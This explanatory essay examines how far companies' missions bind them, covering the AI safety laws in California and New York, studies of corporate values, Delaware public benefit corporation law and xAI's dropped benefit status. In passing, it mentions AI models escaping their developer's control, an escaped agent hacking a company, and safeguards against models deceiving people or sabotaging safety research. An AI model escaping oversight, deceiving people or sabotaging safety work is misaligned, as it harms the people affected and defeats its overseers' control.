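New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is closely modeled on California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and the final version in March 2026. The law firm Davis Polk compares the two states' laws, and the amended text of the RAISE Act is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

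| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for it | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
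| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the act |
| New rules | State can recognize federal standards for incident reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write regulations |

These fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales, and New York's $3 million maximum for a later violation is 0.6%. California's legislature cut its maximum from $10 million, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, and New York reduced its penalties from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For a developer worried about its reputation, a public finding that it broke its own safety rules may matter more than the fine.

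The laws also cover only catastrophic risks, which they define as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The laws don't cover a promise to benefit humanity, protect jobs or treat users kindly. A loss of control is reportable as such only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an escaped agent that hacks a company without injuring anyone might not be reportable unless it met another part of the definition of an incident.

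Employees can't sue to enforce the framework under California's law, but those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents may report violations to the attorney general, and a developer may not punish them for it. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports employees make through it with its directors at least every quarter, though it need not share a report with a director accused in it. This could help shareholders in an oversight suit, because directors who received such reports would find it hard to claim that they had no warning.

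### A dispute over what a framework requires

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 within weeks of the law taking effect. As Fortune (2026) reported in February, OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI had put GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in that category, but The Midas Project said the company appeared to have released it without those safeguards.

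OpenAI replied that its critics had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had clarified in the safety report published with the model that the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk came with the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI may be right, but it had an obvious interest in that reading because it was releasing a model the rule governed.

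SB 53 excuses false statements made in good faith if they were reasonable in the circumstances. That exception does not cover the separate duty to comply with the framework, so an honest misreading could still be a violation. Only the attorney general can ask a court to decide, so the Midas Project can only complain. Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters in February that he was building an AI accountability program (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026).

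### Can a developer weaken its own framework?

A developer can lawfully weaken its framework in both states. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need anyone's approval, and neither law sets a standard for the justification. A company could raise the level of danger at which it promises to stop, explain that its competitors had not stopped, and still comply fully with both laws. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that SB 53 also does not define a "material modification", which leaves room for argument about smaller changes.

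A developer that weakens its framework must still cover every required topic, and it can't keep telling the public that the old safeguards are in place. Adopting looser rules in June should not excuse a violation in May. Because the 30 days to publish run from the change itself, a developer could apparently relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed rule and publish the new framework a few weeks later. But when it releases the model, it has to describe the steps it took under the framework, so it would struggle to hide the change without misleading people.

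These laws therefore hold a developer to its current promise, not its original one. The law requires even less of Starbucks, whose chief executive can replace the mission in a message to staff without giving a reason. Public notice gives employees, customers and legislators a chance to object, but it works only if some of them can make the company reconsider.

Federal opposition could weaken the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to work toward a single national standard, and in January the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A bill to override those laws was pending in June 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Neither the order nor the task force cancels a state law by itself. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, perhaps on free-speech grounds, as Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption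 War* explains. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face hack, it said the law should go further. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

### Enforcers, routes and obstacles

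| Who can act | Legal route | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Investors who lost money on their shares | Securities fraud | Vague ideals are puffery; the statement must have affected the share price |
| Shareholders suing for the company | Directors' duty of oversight | They must prove bad faith; covers central legal and safety risks, not the mission itself |
| Employees | Breach of contract | Mottos are vague, and most employers can dismiss staff freely |
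| Employees who manage catastrophic AI risks | SB 53's whistleblower protections | They can report a violation but not sue over the framework |
| FTC | Ban on unfair or deceptive practices | It needs a specific misleading claim that matters to consumers |
| Consumers and state attorneys general | State consumer-protection laws | Same need for a specific claim; consumers' right to sue varies by state |
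| State attorneys general | Law of charitable purposes | Covers charitable assets, not an ordinary company's mission; depends on officials' priorities |
| Donors | Conditions attached to a gift, or exceptions in state law | Most have no right to sue once they have given the money |
| California's attorney general | SB 53 | Small penalties; the developer can weaken its framework |
| New York's attorney general | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same weaknesses, with higher fines for repeat violations |

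## Do companies act on the missions they state?

A published mission is weak evidence of how a company behaves. Large American companies that advertise integrity on their websites are no more profitable than those that don't, and an early comparison found no link between the values companies advertised and the values their employees saw at work. Companies tend to perform better when employees trust their managers, but nobody has shown which causes the other. Most chief financial officers say they would give up some of their company's value to report steadier profits. A mission that costs money therefore has to compete with quarterly targets, even when the law allows directors to spend on it.

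### What companies advertise and what employees see

Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015) concluded in *The value of corporate culture* that a company's proclaimed values "appear irrelevant" to its performance. According to their 2013 working paper of the same name, in 2011 they read the websites of all the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and sorted the values they found into nine groups. The integrity group, for instance, included honesty, fairness, accountability and "do the right thing". About 85% of the companies advertised at least one value, and twelve advertised values from all nine groups. Innovation was the most common, at 80%, followed by integrity and respect at 70% each.

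A list of values is a public promise similar to a mission statement, and just as easy to make. Companies that advertised integrity had more satisfied customers, but they did not have higher profits, fewer class-action lawsuits or a higher Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets. The researchers suspect that many advertised values are empty, because most companies will put an easy claim on their websites whether or not it is true.

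To find out how managers behaved, Guiso and colleagues used surveys by the Great Place to Work Institute, which ranks employers for *Fortune* magazine. Between 2007 and 2011, about 410,000 full-time employees at 679 companies rated statements from 1 to 5. Two dealt with integrity. One was "Management's actions match its words", and the other was that managers did business honestly and ethically.

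An earlier draft, *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), compared the websites with the surveys directly. For example, it tested whether employees of companies that advertised safety agreed that their workplace was physically safe. The researchers found no correlation between advertised and perceived values, even when they looked only at managers' answers. The websites did bear some relation to what companies did, since companies that spent more on research were more likely to advertise innovation. This comparison is the most direct test of whether companies live up to their stated values, but it calls for some caution because the 2013 version leaves it out.

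Employees' opinions were a better guide to performance than companies' websites. Suppose a listed company rises from the middle of the group to above 84% of the others on "actions match its words". If the scores follow a bell curve, the researchers' lower estimate implies that its Tobin's q would typically rise from the middle to above about 58% of companies.

This correlation has several possible explanations. Honest managers may make a company more valuable, success may make employees think better of their managers, or something else, such as high pay, may improve both. Happy employees also tend to rate everything highly, which psychologists call a halo effect. The researchers tried to remove this effect by adjusting for answers to a statement about physical safety, which has little to do with integrity. When they used "I can be myself around here" instead, the estimated link with Tobin's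 q more than doubled. The link is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

The sample also probably leaves out companies that treat their staff badly, because companies apply to take part. And employees may approve of managers whom customers have reason to distrust. Goldman Sachs was still among the institute's 100 best employers after regulators had accused it of misleading clients.

### Are public companies worse at keeping their word?

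Employees of publicly traded companies rated their managers' integrity about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than employees of similar private companies did. Guiso and colleagues suggest that investors are slow to recognize the value of integrity. They rely on research by the economist Alex Edmans, who found that shares in the 100 best employers later earned unusually high returns, which implies that investors had undervalued them. If so, a chief executive who wants a high share price now will spend too little on keeping promises.

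This would help explain how companies such as Etsy lose their missions without any legal duty to drop them. However, companies choose whether to go public, and those that do may already have differed from those that stay private. Only two companies in the sample had survey results from both before and after they went public. Perceived integrity fell sharply at one and rose slightly at the other, so the surveys can't show that going public was the cause.

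### Does a sense of purpose pay?

In *Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance*, Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim (2019) studied whether companies do better when their employees believe in the purpose of their work. They also used the Great Place to Work surveys, covering 456,666 employees at 429 listed companies over six years. They scored each company on four statements, including "My work has special meaning: this is not just a job."

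The score was unrelated to a company's return on assets or its Tobin's q. The researchers then found, from patterns in the other answers, two kinds of company with a strong sense of purpose. In one, employees also described a friendly, family-like workplace; in the other, they said managers knew where the company was going and made their expectations clear. Only the combination of purpose and clarity was associated with better results in later years. Shares in these companies earned up to 7.6% a year more than their risk would predict.

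The researchers found this pattern only after the simpler measure had failed, so it could be partly luck. ProMarket (2021) reports that the same two kinds of company appeared across the team's studies, which makes the division more believable. Success might also give employees a sense of purpose, rather than purpose leading to success. The researchers doubt this because the link came entirely from middle managers and salaried professionals. The pay of senior executives and sales staff depends most on results, so success should have affected them most, but their answers showed no link. That is a good argument, but it doesn't rule out other explanations, such as a talented chief executive who both explains the strategy well and runs the business well. The researchers do not claim that purpose causes better performance.

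The study also does not test whether a company follows its published mission, since an employee can find work meaningful for reasons that aren't in the mission. But it found that the lower an employee's rank, the weaker their sense of purpose, so a chief executive who sincerely believes in the mission may overestimate how many others do.

### What finance chiefs would give up

*The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) reports a 2003 survey of 401 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers. Asked what they might do if their company was about to miss its quarterly earnings target, about 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if the delay slightly reduced the company's value.

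One question measured this more precisely by asking how likely a company would be to start a project that would lower its earnings this quarter. The company pays 12% a year for its capital, and the project would return 16% at the company's normal level of risk, so it is worth doing. Starting it now would reduce this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share, and stock analysts expect earnings of $1.90 a share.

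| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with the project | Average probability of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project is equally good in every row. The largest drop, 21 percentage points, comes when starting it would make the company miss the analysts' forecast. Technology companies were more sensitive, with an average probability of about 51% in the second row, compared with 61% for other companies.

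The executives said investors punish even small misses because they assume a well-run company could have found the money somewhere. They also worried about their careers. "I miss the target, I'm out of a job," one told the researchers. Only 40% agreed that meeting targets helped employees earn bonuses, so short-term pressure can arise without a pay plan like Silicon Valley Bank's. However, executives may find it easier to admit to worrying about their reputation than about their pay.

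None of the questions mentioned missions. But a mission often needs the kind of spending these executives would cut first, where the cost comes this quarter and the benefit may take years to appear. The board may never hear about the cuts. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006), in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, point out that directors approve projects but don't usually see the ones managers have rejected. An executive at a prominent company told them that it had four very valuable long-term projects and enough money for all of them. It pursued only two because the chief financial officer was worried about the next few quarters' targets.

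This behavior differs from shareholder primacy as Delaware's judges describe it, because an executive who delays a profitable project to meet a forecast makes the company less valuable to its long-term shareholders. Many of the executives said they were choosing the less harmful option, since a fall in the share price also does harm. A court would almost certainly accept that as a business judgment, so neither the mission nor the duty to shareholders offers much protection against pressure to meet forecasts.

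Only about one in ten of the executives approached took part in the survey, and they reported what they thought their companies would do, not what they did. The survey is also more than twenty years old and came soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, which may have made executives prefer cutting spending to adjusting the accounts. Some later evidence suggests that the pressure continued. For *The misrepresentation of earnings*, Dichev, Graham and colleagues (2016) surveyed nearly 400 chief financial officers, who believed that about 20% of companies intentionally distort their earnings in any given period while staying within accounting rules. But this is an opinion about other companies, and it concerns accounting more than investment.

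### The 78% figure

Eric Ries cites the 2003 survey as evidence that financial pressure overrides what a company's leaders want. In his Thought Economics interview, he says 78% of the 401 executives "would intentionally cancel profitable projects" to hit analysts' targets. *Building an Incorruptible Startup*, boardyai's review of his book, repeats the claim.

The survey's 78% figure comes from a different question, which asked how much value the respondent's company would sacrifice to avoid a bumpy earnings path. Of those who answered, 52% said a small amount, 24% a moderate amount and 2% a large amount. The other 22% said none. The question did not mention canceled projects or analysts' targets.

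Ries's claim is closer to the question about the 16% project, but the answers to that question were much less dramatic. When the project would make the company miss its forecast, 10% of respondents said there was no chance that their company would go ahead with it. Even when the company would still meet the forecast, 4% said the same.

Others besides Ries have blurred these results. Graham and colleagues write that "only 59% of the respondents" would take the project, but their table gives 59% as the average probability of taking it. The university's announcement, Fuqua School of Business' *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, applies a similar figure to meeting earnings expectations, but the 78% figure was for smoothing earnings.

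Ries's general point still holds after the correction, since most of the executives admitted they would trade some value for better-looking results. But most described small sacrifices. If companies sacrifice their missions in the same way, they probably take a little money and staff time from them in each difficult quarter, without having to decide to abandon them.

### The Business Roundtable's promise

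In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, withdrew its support for shareholder primacy. In a new statement on corporate purpose, it said companies should serve customers, employees, suppliers, communities and shareholders. The statement did not change any company's charter or the duties of its directors.

A chief executive who expected the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement on corporate purpose to change how the company was run would normally have taken it to the board. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita contacted the companies whose chief executives had signed it and asked who had approved the decision. Of the 48 that answered, only one said that its board had. Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal, who study accounting, found that the signers' companies broke environmental and labor laws more often than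 other companies in the same industries. The difference may have existed before the statement, so this does not show that signing made any company behave worse, but it does make the signature a poor way to identify responsible companies.

Defenders of the statement can reply that it described what well-run companies were already doing, so it needed no vote and should not have led to visible changes. The law partly supports this reply, because directors may treat workers and suppliers well whenever they can connect doing so to the company's future. But if the statement only described existing practice, it gave workers and communities nothing new to rely on.

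In *Should Corporations Have a Purpose?*, Fisch and Solomon saw little sign that companies meant to write their stated purposes into their charters. They regard most statements of purpose as too vague to guide managers or protect them legally. For example, Philip Morris says on its website that it strives to contribute to "the global sustainability agenda". Fisch and Solomon observe that no such statement can make its cigarettes healthy.

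They do think a statement of purpose can be useful if it is specific enough to guide decisions and rule some things out. Employees, customers and investors could then choose which companies to deal with and see where they still needed a contract or regulation to protect them. A company can also make its purpose believable by giving up money for it. Gartenberg and colleagues cite the American pharmacy chain CVS, which stopped selling cigarettes, a multibillion-dollar business, to show its commitment to customers' health. Anyone could check that it had done so by visiting a store.

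### Hiring and pressure from staff

A mission might still influence a company through its employees, even if no court would enforce it. Guiso and colleagues explain how this could work at a company known for excellent customer service. An employee can make slightly less effort today with little harm to the company's reputation. The board can't write a contract that prevents this, because small lapses are hard to prove. If the company instead treats good service as a value that nobody may trade for profit, it may attract people who already care about service. Colleagues can also notice rudeness that no court could measure, and shun the person responsible.

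The evidence for the hiring effect is thin. Guiso and colleagues could not directly test whether advertised values attract better-matched employees. In their 2011 draft, they argue that hiring is unlikely to explain the values employees share, since those values bore no relation to the advertised ones. Even a real reputation for integrity was not consistently linked to recruitment. Companies with higher integrity scores received more applications per job when the researchers adjusted for one survey statement, but fewer when they adjusted for the other. They say only a field experiment could convincingly show that integrity improves performance, and the same probably applies to a mission's effect on hiring.

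Employees can enforce an unwritten rule against one another, but they will stop taking it seriously if senior managers ignore it. When managers depart from the mission, staff can complain, organize or leave. The Google engineers who invoked "don't be evil" tried to hold their employer to its own words, and they lost their jobs.

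## Does writing the mission into the charter bind the company?

A company can write its mission into its charter by becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors must weigh a named public benefit against shareholders' returns. The directors may spend money on the mission for its own sake, or sell the company to a lower bidder who will keep the mission, but the law seldom compels them to do either. Judges accept almost any informed and disinterested decision, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the two interests, and shareholders still elect the board.

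### What directors must balance

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a public benefit corporation (PBC) to identify itself as one in the heading of its charter and to name at least one specific public benefit in its purpose clause. A public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduction in a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than the shareholders as shareholders. The effect can be medical, environmental, educational, religious, artistic or technological, among other things. No official judges whether the benefit is ambitious or even measurable, so founders can choose wording that would be hard to violate.

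The balancing duty in Section 365(a) requires the board to run the company in a way that balances the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. The statute doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Suppose a coffee roaster's charter names better incomes for growers as its public benefit. In a good year, the board could pay growers an extra $5 million, or pay them an extra $1 million and raise the dividend by $4 million. Both decisions balance the interests in some way, and a court has no formula for deciding that either is wrong.

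Still, because the roaster is a PBC, its directors can justify the extra pay by saying that they wanted the growers to earn more. In an ordinary company they would have to connect it to long-term profit, however loosely. Henry Ford's ambition to employ more men would have been a legitimate reason for his policy if his company's charter had named it as a benefit, though he would still have had to consider the Dodge brothers' financial interests as shareholders.

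Section 365(b) makes the duty very easy to satisfy. It treats directors as having met their fiduciary duties if their decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This provision, known as a safe harbor, protects a board equally whether it favors the mission or the dividend.

### Who can sue

The growers in the example can't sue the directors for neglecting them. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Under section 367, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance these interests, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares when they sue. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

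The stake shareholders need to sue depends heavily on whether the company is listed. At a private PBC worth $10 billion, a group of shareholders needs stock worth $200 million. If the company lists at the same value, the group needs only $2 million, or 0.02% of the stock. Listing therefore makes a suit much more practical, but it also brings in many shareholders who may have no interest in the mission.

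A shareholder who won would probably collect no damages from the directors. Delaware companies can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365(c), a failure to balance doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith for this purpose, unless the directors have a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. Owning company shares doesn't by itself create a conflict. The more realistic remedy is a court order stopping a decision before the company carries it out.

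Shareholders also need information. At least every two years, a PBC must send them a statement that covers the objectives its board has set for the public benefit and for the people the company affects, the standards the board has chosen to measure progress, factual results, and an assessment of the company's success. Unless its charter or bylaws require it, the company does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, so customers who want to know whether a PBC has kept its promise may have no right to see the statement.

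### A majority can take the mission out

Delaware originally made it hard for an ordinary company to become a PBC or for a PBC to become an ordinary company. Until 2020, two-thirds of the outstanding voting stock had to approve giving up PBC status. The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required the same vote to become a PBC, a lower threshold than the 90% that applied to Etsy before its share sale.

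Legislators reduced both thresholds to a simple majority in 2020, the National Law Review reported. They also ended appraisal rights for shareholders who objected, according to Faegre Drinker's *New Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law*. They applied the same lower threshold to mergers that turn PBC shares into shares of an ordinary company. A PBC can now give up its status mostly as it would amend its charter in any other way, under the general rule described in JD Supra's *Delaware Implements Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law*.

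The 2020 change from a two-thirds vote to a majority made the public benefit corporation (PBC) more attractive to companies with public shareholders. In early 2021 Veeva Systems, which sells software to drug makers, became the first listed company to convert. But the change also weakened the commitment. Suppose a founder who cares about the mission owns 35% of a PBC's votes. Before 2020 she could alone stop the company from giving up PBC status, because the other shareholders held only 65%, short of two-thirds. Now a majority is enough, so she needs allies with about another 15%.

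The directors who propose the change are still directors of a PBC, so they presumably have to balance the three interests in deciding whether to propose it. They would have the usual safe harbor. Shareholders have no such duty when they vote, and most are free to consider only their own returns.

### The rescue of MPower

For more than a decade, judges rarely had reason to explain how the balancing duty works. The first ruling on a PBC that was changing owners came on July 29, 2026. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Cook (2026), a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, considered the rescue of MPower Financing, a PBC that had lent more than $600 million to international students. Its mission is to give them the chance to study in the United States. The judge dismissed the case before trial, so the facts come mainly from the complaint, which he had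 to accept as true.

MPower's lenders required it to have at least $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025. It had tried and failed to raise money by selling shares at more than $20 each. Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, owned 25.5% of the common stock and had lent the company nearly $109 million. On January 20 they offered $15 million in new financing. On January 30, the day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million but added the condition that they could convert their existing loans into stock at $2.04 a share (later increased to $2.25), compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021.

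The low price would greatly reduce the other shareholders' stake in the company. At $15.50, loans of $109 million would have converted into about 7 million new shares, but at $2.25 they would convert into about 48 million. The funds would own nearly 85% of the company. They also obtained the right to appoint seven directors, and MPower would need their consent to issue stock, borrow, merge, change its corporate documents or hire and fire managers.

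The board approved the terms on January 31 without promising the funds exclusivity, and Tilden Park's two representatives did not vote. It then gave the decision to a committee of three independent directors, who hired their own lawyers and a financial adviser, Gordian Capital, to look for a deal that would cost the other shareholders less. Gordian turned away a group of existing shareholders who offered $20 million. The company's lawyer and chief executive recommended a shareholder vote, and in March holders of more than half the stock wrote to object and ask for one. The committee approved the deal on March 28 without a shareholder vote.

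Investors with nearly 30% of the common stock sued, alleging that the committee had breached its duties and that the funds had helped it do so. At an ordinary company, handing control to the funds would have triggered the Revlon duty to seek the best price for shareholders. Cook had to decide whether that duty applied to a PBC.

Cook distinguished between what directors should do and how strictly a court reviews what they did. Revlon conflicts with the statute as an instruction to directors, because a board cannot make price its only objective while also balancing two other interests. He therefore held that directors of a PBC have no duty to maximize the price. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) describes the decision the same way. But Cook thought that the closer judicial review used in sales of control might survive in a modified form, which he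 called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny. A court would ask whether the directors' balancing fell within a reasonable range.

He did not have to settle that point, because the investors could not overcome the safe harbor. They conceded that the committee members were disinterested and that they had no facts showing gross negligence. They alleged that Gordian should have searched the market more thoroughly, but that concerned only the shareholders' money, one of the three interests. They did not allege that the committee had failed to inform itself about students or anyone else the company affected. The deal was also not so bad that no sensible person would approve it, since MPower received cash it urgently needed.

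The investors later argued that the committee had done no balancing at all. Cook rejected this because they had not made this claim in their complaint and had no facts to support it. They could have asked to inspect the company's records before suing, but did not. He dismissed the case permanently. The claim that the funds had aided a breach also failed, because directors within the safe harbor have not committed one.

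Cook did not decide whether "informed" means avoiding gross negligence or meeting the stricter test of taking reasonable steps. He also did not decide whether PBC enhanced scrutiny applies at all, or what happens when the directors who make a decision are independent but others on the board have a conflict. A trial judge's ruling does not bind Delaware's Supreme Court, which could view Revlon differently.

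The case shows how the law protects directors, but it is a poor test of whether the mission binds the company. Nobody claimed that the rescue would hurt international students, who may well have been better off with a surviving lender. The investors were complaining about their own losses. The committee used the freedom that the mission gave it to approve a deal that could let the two funds remove the public benefit from the charter. Once the funds convert their loans, they will have far more than the majority of votes needed to do so.

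### A $100 bid and a $90 bid

The ruling matters most when buyers offer different prices and have different plans for the company. Suppose a company with 10 million shares makes cheap hearing aids. One buyer offers $100 a share in cash and will close the low-cost line, while another offers $90 in cash and will keep it. Accepting the lower bid would give shareholders $100 million less.

If an ordinary Delaware corporation puts itself up for sale, its directors must try to get the best price. They can still choose a $90 bid over a $100 bid if the higher one looks likely to fall through. Suppose the $90 bid is certain to close, and the shares would be worth $60 after a failed sale. If *p* is the chance that the $100 bid closes, its expected value is 100*p* + 60(1 − *p*), which equals $90 when *p* is 75%. The board could therefore reasonably take the lower bid if it thought *p* was below 75%.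 But it cannot take the lower bid in order to keep customers from losing their hearing aids.

| Decision | Ordinary corporation | PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Accept $100, ending the mission | The board should normally do this | The board may do this after weighing all three interests |
| Accept $90 because it is more likely to close | The board may do this | The board may do this |
| Accept $90 to keep the mission | This would breach the board's duty | The board may do this after weighing all three interests |

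A PBC's directors would need to find out how many customers depend on the cheap product, whether those customers could buy another, what each buyer plans for employees, and what the shareholders would give up. If the directors have no stake in either bid beyond their shares, a court will probably accept whichever they choose. In a 2014 article that Cook quotes, Leo Strine called freedom from Revlon one of the statute's most important consequences. Cook also quotes Frederick Alexander and co-authors, who were more cautious and thought a court might still require reasonable efforts to increase the total value of a deal before deferring to the board on how to divide it. Under that approach, the directors should at least ask the second buyer for $95.

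Shareholders who want the extra $10 could still vote down the $90 deal, since a merger normally needs their approval. They could then elect directors who prefer the higher bid, and the safe harbor would protect those directors too.

Even a successful sale at $90 might not save the hearing aids. The buyer would own every share, so it could change the charter or close the product line a year later, and the old shareholders would be gone. To get something lasting for the $100 million, the board would have to negotiate a contract that someone else, such as a patients' charity, could enforce after the sale.

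### Danone keeps its mission and removes its chief executive

Danone, the French maker of yogurt and bottled water, put a mission in its bylaws under a different law. French companies have one governing document, the *statuts*, usually called bylaws in English, which also serves the purpose of a Delaware charter. Since 2019, a company that states a purpose and social and environmental objectives in its *statuts* can call itself a *société à mission*, a company with a mission. A committee that includes at least one employee must monitor progress toward the objectives, and an independent outside body must verify it.

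Danone's shareholders approved the change in June 2020 with more than 99% of the votes. The company's purpose was to bring health through food to as many people as possible. Emmanuel Faber, its chairman and chief executive, told shareholders that they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman, the economist who argued that a company's social responsibility is to increase its profits.

In March 2021, less than nine months later, the board removed Faber from both jobs. Two investment firms with small stakes, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, had campaigned for new leadership. They complained that Danone's shares had done worse than those of competitors such as Nestlé, and argued that one person should not hold both posts. The mission did not help Faber keep his jobs, because French law protects the text in the *statuts* but lets the board choose the chief executive.

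The mission stayed in the *statuts* after Faber left, and the committee that monitored it remained, so investors had not defeated the mission. A new chief executive might pursue the same objectives more competently. Faber was hardly indifferent to costs, having announced plans in late 2020 to cut up to 2,000 jobs. The episode does show that a near-unanimous vote for a mission is weak evidence of shareholders' patience, since the vote, unlike waiting for the share price to recover, cost them nothing.

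French law gives outsiders one right that Delaware law does not. If a company breaks the rules for a *société à mission*, a public prosecutor or any interested person can ask a court to order it to stop using that label. This is a useful check on false advertising, but it doesn't force the company to carry out its mission.

### How xAI dropped its benefit status

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, gave up its legal commitment altogether. Its founders registered it in Nevada as a for-profit company on March 9, 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), the state's online business record. The next month it amended its charter to become a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC, with the stated purpose of having a "material positive impact" on society and the environment overall. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported that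 Nevada law would require the company to get an outside assessment every year and to publish a report on its impact.

In May 2024 xAI amended its charter again and ended its status as a Nevada benefit corporation (Future of Life Institute, *Company Structure and Mandate*, 2026). It did not announce the change. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, xAI still described itself as a Nevada benefit corporation from November 2024 until at least May 2025. Its lawyers may not have known about the change, but that would confirm how little attention the commitment received. In spring 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) still analyzed xAI alongside OpenAI and Anthropic as a company whose unusual structure reflected concerns about AI safety. Journalists reported the change in August 2025, about fifteen months after it happened.

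Since then xAI has lost its independence as well. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its public share offering, states that the rocket company acquired xAI's parent, X.AI Holdings, on February 2, 2026. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). In July xAI took the name SpaceXAI, Moon reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026).

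The AI business is now part of SpaceX, a Texas corporation that went public in June 2026, and there is no sign that xAI ever restored its benefit status. According to SpaceX's filing, Musk can elect the whole board through his shares, some of which carry ten votes each. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, puts his share of the votes at about 84%. The parent company may soon change again, since SpaceX and Tesla were discussing a merger in November. Any public mission the AI business announces is now an ordinary mission statement, which Musk and his managers can drop whenever they want.

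A company can stop being a benefit corporation by amending its charter, but other laws, including state safety laws, still apply to it. SpaceX's first S-1 filing listed California's and New York's AI safety laws among the regulatory risks facing xAI, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026).

SpaceX's filing treats xAI and SpaceX as under common control before they merged. A charter does very little to restrain someone who both writes the mission and controls the votes. Requiring Musk to give notice before changing the charter might have helped other investors or the public. Without that requirement, even people who study AI companies' charters for a living could miss the amendment.

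### Do PBCs behave differently?

There is little good evidence about whether PBCs serve the public better than other companies. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, a law firm's commentary on the MPower ruling, counts nearly two dozen PBCs that trade on public markets or plan to, in industries from banking to AI. That shows investors will buy their shares, but not what the companies do with the money.

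In 2015 the law professor J. Haskell Murray looked for the annual reports that several states other than Delaware require benefit corporations to publish, and found them for fewer than one in ten of the companies he checked. Many of those companies were very small and new, so large listed companies may do much better. His search would be hard to repeat in Delaware, where a PBC may send its statement only to shareholders. Simply comparing the results of benefit corporations with those of ordinary companies would also be misleading, because founders who choose the benefit form probably care more about a mission to begin with. Their companies might have behaved the same way under an ordinary charter.

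Supporters can reasonably answer that the main benefit is legal permission, which matters most in rare situations such as a sale. Investors in a PBC also know from the start that the directors may put another goal ahead of the dividend. That fair warning might have helped craigslist's founders in their fight with eBay.

Skeptics object that this permission makes directors less accountable to the only people who can discipline them. A board can blame almost any poor result on its mission, and MPower's other shareholders could not even get a vote on a deal that would cut their combined stake from 74.5% to 15%. Fan and Nguyen worry that AI start-ups that write public goals into their structures may neglect ordinary good governance. They would rather have the law require every AI start-up to have a board safety committee. They also point out that venture capital investors often hold most of a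 start-up's votes and can use them to replace its managers. Naming a public benefit in the charter does not change that power.

The skeptics are right that the standard PBC form is a weak restraint, but it does let a board protect the mission during a sale without pretending to maximize the price. The form is most useful to a company whose directors and shareholders already care about the mission, and it does very little for the public if they don't.

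### Writing a stronger charter

Founders can write stricter requirements into the charter than the statute imposes. The charter can require an annual public report and outside certification. It can also provide that a failure to balance interests counts as bad faith, which would expose directors to damages. That provision might make good directors harder to recruit, and few founders are likely to want it.

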